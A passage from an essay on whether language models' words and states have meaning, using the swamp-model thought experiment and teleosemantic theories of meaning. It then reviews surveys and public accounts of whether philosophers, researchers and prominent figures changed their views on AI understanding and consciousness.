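On Coelho Mollo and Millière's theory, the trained chatbot can have states about uranium, but the swamp model can't at first, because it meets neither condition. They also suggested in 2023 that a model can acquire a temporary function from worked examples in its prompt. If so, the swamp model might start representing things during its first conversation, much as Swampman does on Shea's theory.

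Grindrod prefers to ask whether a model's words have meaning, rather than whether its internal states do. He uses Gareth Evans's distinction between people who know the bearer of a name and people who have only picked up the name from others. Aristotle's friends could add to the information associated with his name by meeting him, while everyone today relies on what others have passed on. Grindrod argues that a language model uses names the way people today use Aristotle's, and that this is a perfectly good way to use them.

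He also applies Millikan's account of language, on which a word stays in use because it is useful to speakers and hearers. A new instance of the word has meaning if that history helps to explain why it appeared. Putnam imagined an ant whose trail in the sand happens to spell a sentence. The history of the words doesn't explain the ant's trail, but it helps to explain what a language model writes, because the model learned from a vast record of people using words for their own purposes.

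The swamp model starts out like the ant, since its words don't come from earlier speakers. But if a user asks about Birmingham and the model repeats the name, that word comes from an earlier speaker. On Millikan's account, its first reply could therefore contain some real words among many that only look like words. The same would be true of Swampman if he repeated the name of someone he had just met.

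Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, reaches a similar result from Saul Kripke's theory of names. On that theory, "Aristotle" refers to Aristotle because a chain of speakers leads back to the people who named him. Kripke also required each speaker to intend to use the name as the previous one did. Language models may not meet this requirement, since Koch assumes that they have no mental states like ours. He argues that whoever uses the name only needs to have no intention of using it differently, so the names a model uses can inherit their reference from its training text.

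Koch contrasts a language model with a random letter generator that happens to produce "Kripke was a philosopher", and holds that the generator's output isn't even a sentence of English. The swamp model had no training text to inherit reference from, so on his theory its names wouldn't refer to anyone until it had learned names from its users.

Green replies in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning* that Koch's requirement is too weak. If a woman used Barack Obama's name but told us she didn't intend to refer to anybody, we would doubt that she was talking about the former president. Green adds that Koch's approach doesn't cover words like "not" and "every", which don't name anything.

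Green argues more simply that models perform what J. L. Austin called phatic acts, which means they produce expressions in a way that is sensitive to grammar. Someone who doesn't know what the Swahili sentence "Mbwa anabweka" means can still perform a phatic act by saying it, and the words will still mean that the dog barks. If dust happens to settle in the shape of the same sentence, grammar has played no part, and Green says the dust contains no words.

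The swamp model is a harder case for Green than the dust. Chance assembled the model, but once it is running, its sentences are grammatical because of how it processes grammar. If sensitivity to grammar is the only test, the swamp model uses words just as the trained chatbot does. Green mentions design when he explains why machines can perform phatic acts, so he might exclude the swamp model because nobody designed it to use a language. But then he would be relying on history as well.

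Other researchers think that even the trained chatbot's text is meaningless. Emily Bender and colleagues, who called language models "stochastic parrots", argue that the models produce text without communicative intent. Fintan Mallory holds that treating the text as meaningful is a useful fiction. Green answers that a lack of intent shows only that the model doesn't mean anything by its words, which can still have their usual meaning, as the Swahili sentence does. If Bender and Mallory are right, neither the trained chatbot's text nor the swamp model's has meaning, so their different pasts don't matter.

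### Could a result count for or against history?

No experiment on the two chatbots as they are now could tell them apart. They would give the same answers, a probe would find the same information in both, and changing their internal activity would have the same effects. So if meaning depends on history, we can't measure meaning by examining the model alone.

*Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that software can work out what a network's states represent from the relations among them, and concludes that the network's structure determines the content. Both sides can accept the finding without agreeing on that conclusion, because the software would get the same results from a swamp network. People who think structure is enough will say the software has found meaning in both networks, while Millikan could say it has found the same structure in both, but only one has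 the history that makes this structure a representation.

An experiment can test whether a particular model meets the conditions of a history-based theory. For example, researchers could save copies of a model throughout training to see when a state appears, then repeat the training with data in which the information the state carries is useless. If the state appeared anyway, training probably hadn't selected it for carrying that information. On Coelho Mollo and Millière's theory, the state would then not be about what it seemed to be about. But the experiment wouldn't show whether their theory is true.

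History-based theories are most persuasive when we want to say that something has made a mistake. Suppose two companies train models from the same starting weights, with the same settings, on a geography file that gives Sydney as the capital of Australia. One company thinks the file is accurate, and the other wants a comic character who gets geography wrong. The two models can end up with identical weights and both answer "Sydney". That answer is a failure for the first company and a success for the second, but nothing in the weights shows which model has failed.

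Unlike a swamp model, this pair would be easy to make, but making it wouldn't settle the argument. A supporter of history-based theories could say the pair shows why we need to know a model's past to tell whether it has made an error. An opponent could say that only the companies' purposes differ, and that the two models' states represent the same things. Even someone who thinks meaning depends on history might agree with the opponent, because the models were trained identically.

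An actual swamp model would matter most to Papineau, who set the Swampman case aside because it is imaginary. If the model's states were about anything, they would refute his version of teleosemantics, but nobody could establish that they were without first deciding whether meaning needs a history. For everyone else, the model would prove only that such a thing can exist, which few of them doubt.

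## Whether philosophers and researchers changed their minds

Most philosophers could watch someone build a swamp model without changing their views about meaning. To find out whether real language models have changed more minds, we would need to ask the same people the same questions before and after the models appeared. Hardly anyone has done this, so most of the evidence comes from one-off surveys and people writing about their own views.

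People can also change their minds in more than one way. They may reach a new verdict on whether machines understand, keep the old verdict with less confidence, or decide that a thought experiment was about something other than what they had thought.

### Philosophers in 2020

The best record of philosophers' opinions is PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, from an online survey in October and November 2020. The organisers invited 7,685 philosophers, and 1,785 (23%) completed it. The table shows how many accepted or leaned towards each answer.

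| Question | Answers | Respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese room: understands or doesn't understand? | Doesn't understand 67%, understands 18% | 1,031 |
| Mind: physicalism or non-physicalism? | Physicalism 52%, non-physicalism 32% | 1,733 |
| Are some current AI systems conscious? | Yes 3%, no 82% | 1,092 |
| Are some future AI systems conscious? | Yes 39%, no 27% | 1,092 |

The last two rows come from a single question, "for which groups are some members conscious?", which also covered animals, plants and particles. More philosophers attributed consciousness to flies (35%) than to current AI systems. About a third took neither side on future AI systems. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus had expected philosophers to be more open to conscious machines, predicting that about 53% would say yes for future systems (Pablo, 2019, *PhilPapers survey mini-series*).

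The Chinese room result is hard to interpret because the question doesn't specify whether it is about the man or the whole system. A supporter of the systems reply could have hesitated over either answer. More respondents favoured functionalism (33% of 1,020) than the view that the room understands. Some functionalists may therefore doubt that Searle's rulebook has the right causal organisation, although not everyone answered both questions.

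None of the 100 questions listed in PhilPapers' *Survey questions* concerns the Turing test, Mary's room, the inverted spectrum or swampman. The question closest to swampman was what makes thoughts be about things. The most popular answer, chosen by 35% of 717 respondents, was "causal/teleological", which combines teleosemantics with theories that don't require a history of selection.

The survey took place a few months after OpenAI described GPT-3 and two years before ChatGPT was released, so it is a fairly good record of opinion before most philosophers had used a chatbot that could converse well. PhilPapers doesn't appear to have published a later survey to compare it with. Its 2009 survey also asked about physicalism, but the questions about the Chinese room and AI were new in 2020.

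The earlier survey suggests that philosophers as a group change their views slowly. Among those who took part in both 2009 and 2020, support for most positions shifted by less than two percentage points. These are net figures, so some people may have changed their minds in opposite directions. In July, Bauer (2026) announced in *Survey* that Ivar Hannikainen and Joshua Knobe were collecting philosophers' intuitions about thought experiments to compare with other people's.

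### Researchers on whether models understand

For *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022), Michael, Holtzman and colleagues surveyed 327 researchers who had recently published on language technology. They ran the survey in May and June 2022, shortly before ChatGPT was released, and asked whether some model "trained only on text, given enough data and computational resources," could understand language "in some non-trivial sense". Of those who took a side, 51% agreed, and 67% agreed when the model also had images or other data.

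The survey deliberately left "understand" undefined, and the answers varied a lot between groups. In the United States, 61% of researchers agreed that a model could learn to understand from text alone, compared with 31% in Europe. Only 36% of all respondents thought that text-based tests could measure understanding, so some evidently believed that a model could learn to understand from text even though such tests couldn't show it.

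Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025), in *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*, surveyed 303 researchers between November 2024 and January 2025. Respondents chose from a list the abilities they thought current systems such as ChatGPT lacked. Only 36% said current systems lacked language understanding, and Højer and colleagues see this as a change from the even split in 2022.

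The comparison is weak evidence that opinion shifted, though it may well have. Michael and colleagues asked what some possible model could do, while Højer and colleagues asked what existing models can't do. The later sample also included neuroscientists and others outside language technology. More importantly, respondents who left a box blank didn't necessarily think models had that ability. For example, 47% left the box for embodiment (having a place in a physical environment) blank, although ChatGPT has no body.

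In the same survey, only 29% agreed that current systems are intelligent. About 56% of students agreed, compared with roughly 23% of senior researchers. If today's students keep their views, opinion in the field could change a great deal over the next few decades without anybody changing their mind. But students may become more sceptical as they get older, and we can't tell from a survey taken once which will happen.

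### Experts and the public on consciousness

Surveys about consciousness ask whether a system experiences anything, not whether it understands. In May 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues asked 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults how likely it was that some AI system already had subjective experience (*Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, 2025). The median answer was 1% among the researchers and 5% among the public. The researchers' mean was higher, about 12%, because a minority thought it quite likely. For 2100, the medians were 70% among the researchers and 60% among the public.

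Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, put similar questions to 67 experts in February and March 2025. The median expert gave a 90% chance that a computer system could in principle have subjective experience, and a 20% chance that one would exist by 2030. These probability estimates can't be compared directly with the 39% of philosophers who accepted conscious future AI in 2020, because the 39% is a share of respondents. Caviola and Saad also warn that they probably recruited too many people who find conscious machines plausible.

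Ordinary users can look credulous or sceptical, depending on how researchers count their answers. University of Waterloo's *Is AI conscious?* describes a study in which two-thirds of people attributed some degree of consciousness to tools like ChatGPT. This result may be compatible with the public's median estimate of 5% in Dreksler and colleagues' survey. If a hundred people each thought there was a 5% chance that ChatGPT was conscious, a researcher could report either that all of them allowed for some consciousness or that all of them thought it very unlikely.

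*What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) reports the closest thing to a before-and-after measurement. The Sentience Institute, a research organisation, asked Americans many of the same questions in 2021 and 2023, before and after ChatGPT appeared, and collected 3,500 responses. Only nine of 93 measures changed significantly, but one was how much of a mind people saw in AI, and in particular whether they thought current systems could think analytically. This is good evidence that public opinion moved a little. It can't show that using a chatbot caused the change, since people also read a great deal about AI in those two years, and it doesn't measure what philosophers think.

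### People who changed their view

The biologist Richard Dawkins spent three days talking to Anthropic's chatbot Claude in 2026 and came away thinking it was conscious. Sorbonne Université's *Two replies to Dawkins on AI consciousness* recounts that Claude wrote sonnets, analysed Dawkins's unpublished novel and said that it didn't know whether it had experiences. Dawkins answered, "You may not know you are conscious, but you bloody well are."

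Dawkins's reason was the Turing test. In *If a machine can make jokes and write poetry* (2026), he explains that people had found it easy to accept that a machine that passed might be conscious, because passing had seemed "a very big if". He now thinks machines have passed, so he concludes that they might be conscious. His verdict about machines is new, but he presents the principle behind it as an old one, so the essay gives people who never accepted that principle little reason to agree with him.

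The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter lost confidence in his old view without clearly adopting a new one. In June 2022 he wrote in *The Economist* that GPT-3 was "cluelessly clueless", meaning it had no idea that it had no idea what it was saying. A year later he told an interviewer that it was traumatic when "your most core beliefs about the world start collapsing". He had thought that a network that passes information in only one direction could not produce anything like deep thought, and the newer models made him doubt this. But within days he also published a complaint about how badly GPT-4 had imitated his writing.

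In the same month as Hofstadter, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, then a vice president at Google, wrote in *The Economist* that he felt "the ground shift" under his feet when talking to language models. He was impressed that a model could follow a story in which several children guess at one another's feelings. He said he increasingly felt he was talking to something intelligent, but he did not quite conclude that he was.

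Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had long thought that they could understand language, though he too is often described as a convert. In 2023 he told *MIT Technology Review* that he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether these systems would become more intelligent than people. He changed his mind about how they compare with brains because GPT-4 held far more knowledge than any person, with far fewer connections than a human brain, and because copies of a model can share what they learn.

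We can't tell from these cases how common such changes are, because a famous scientist's change of mind gets a magazine article, while people who try a chatbot and keep their views usually don't announce it. Not every change of mind in this area was due to AI, either. Frank Jackson gave up his argument about Mary decades before people could talk to language models.

### People who kept their view

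Several prominent critics have written about the new models and have not changed their minds. Emily Bender, who co-wrote the octopus story, told *The Washington Post* in 2022 that people "haven't learned how to stop imagining a mind behind them". In her view, readers supply the meaning themselves, so more fluent text strengthens the illusion and is not evidence against her position.

Noam Chomsky and two co-authors argued in *The New York Times* in 2023 that a model like ChatGPT is "a lumbering statistical engine for pattern matching". One of their reasons was that languages no human could learn are as easy for such models to learn as real ones, so the models' success reveals little about human language. Julie Kallini and colleagues tested this in 2024 and found that small GPT-2 models learned several artificial "impossible" languages less well than English. The result counts against that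 reason, though Chomsky has others.

In *Which AI's Might be Conscious, and Why it Matters*, the philosopher Susan Schneider maintains that models like ChatGPT are not conscious, but calls some other AI systems "serious contenders". She was already cautious about chatbots in 2017, when she and the astrophysicist Edwin Turner proposed a test of machine consciousness based on conversation. They restricted the test to machines that had been kept away from human writing about the mind, because other machines might simply repeat what people say about their experiences. Language models fail that condition, so she had no reason to change her mind because of what they say about themselves.

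The psychologist Gary Marcus, who has criticised language models for years, thought Dawkins had confused intelligence with consciousness. He could accept everything Dawkins reported about Claude's abilities without accepting that Claude feels anything.

*The Philosophy of Language Models*, a 2026 survey article, traces disputes about the models to deeper disagreements about language and thought. Those disagreements help explain why the same sonnet can persuade Dawkins but not Bender. They also mean that someone who doesn't change their mind isn't necessarily being stubborn. Bender and Schneider had said beforehand why fluent text wouldn't convince them.

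Openness to conscious machines isn't always new either. In 2017, the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene and two colleagues argued that self-driving cars could be conscious after a few fairly simple changes, as Eric Schwitzgebel points out in *AI and Consciousness*. If a 2026 survey counted Dehaene among those who take machine consciousness seriously, that wouldn't show that ChatGPT had changed his mind.

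### Changing what the thought experiment was for

Dawkins accuses his opponents of a "hasty scramble to move the goalposts", saying they accepted the Turing test as a test of consciousness until machines passed it. Haggstrom, in *On AI consciousness, the Turing test, solipsism and Richard Dawkins' new essay*, replies that readers don't usually take Turing's paper to be about consciousness. Turing warned that if thinking required consciousness, you could only be sure that a machine thinks by being that machine. So Dawkins himself may have changed what the test was for, although Haggstrom adds that Turing's intentions have little bearing on whether Claude is conscious.

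Some people probably revised their account of the test once machines passed it, as Jones and Bergen did openly. Others had rejected the test all along. To tell the two groups apart, we would have to check what each person wrote earlier, but most people wrote nothing about it.

The purpose of the Chinese room also changed, long before language models. Robert Wright, in the Nonzero article that credits models with understanding, notes that Searle described his argument differently over the years. In 2010 Searle wrote that it had shown that running a program is not enough "for consciousness or intentionality". According to Wright, Searle discussed intentionality in the 1980 paper but never mentioned consciousness, and he seems not to have realised that he had added it later.

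The finding that the Othello network represents the board internally is at least relevant if Searle's argument is about intentionality, but it hardly matters if the argument is about consciousness. A defender of Searle could therefore accept all the research on what models represent, decide that the argument was about consciousness all along, and go on saying that computers don't understand. In a survey like PhilPapers', she would choose "doesn't understand" both before and after, so the results wouldn't show that she had changed her mind about anything.
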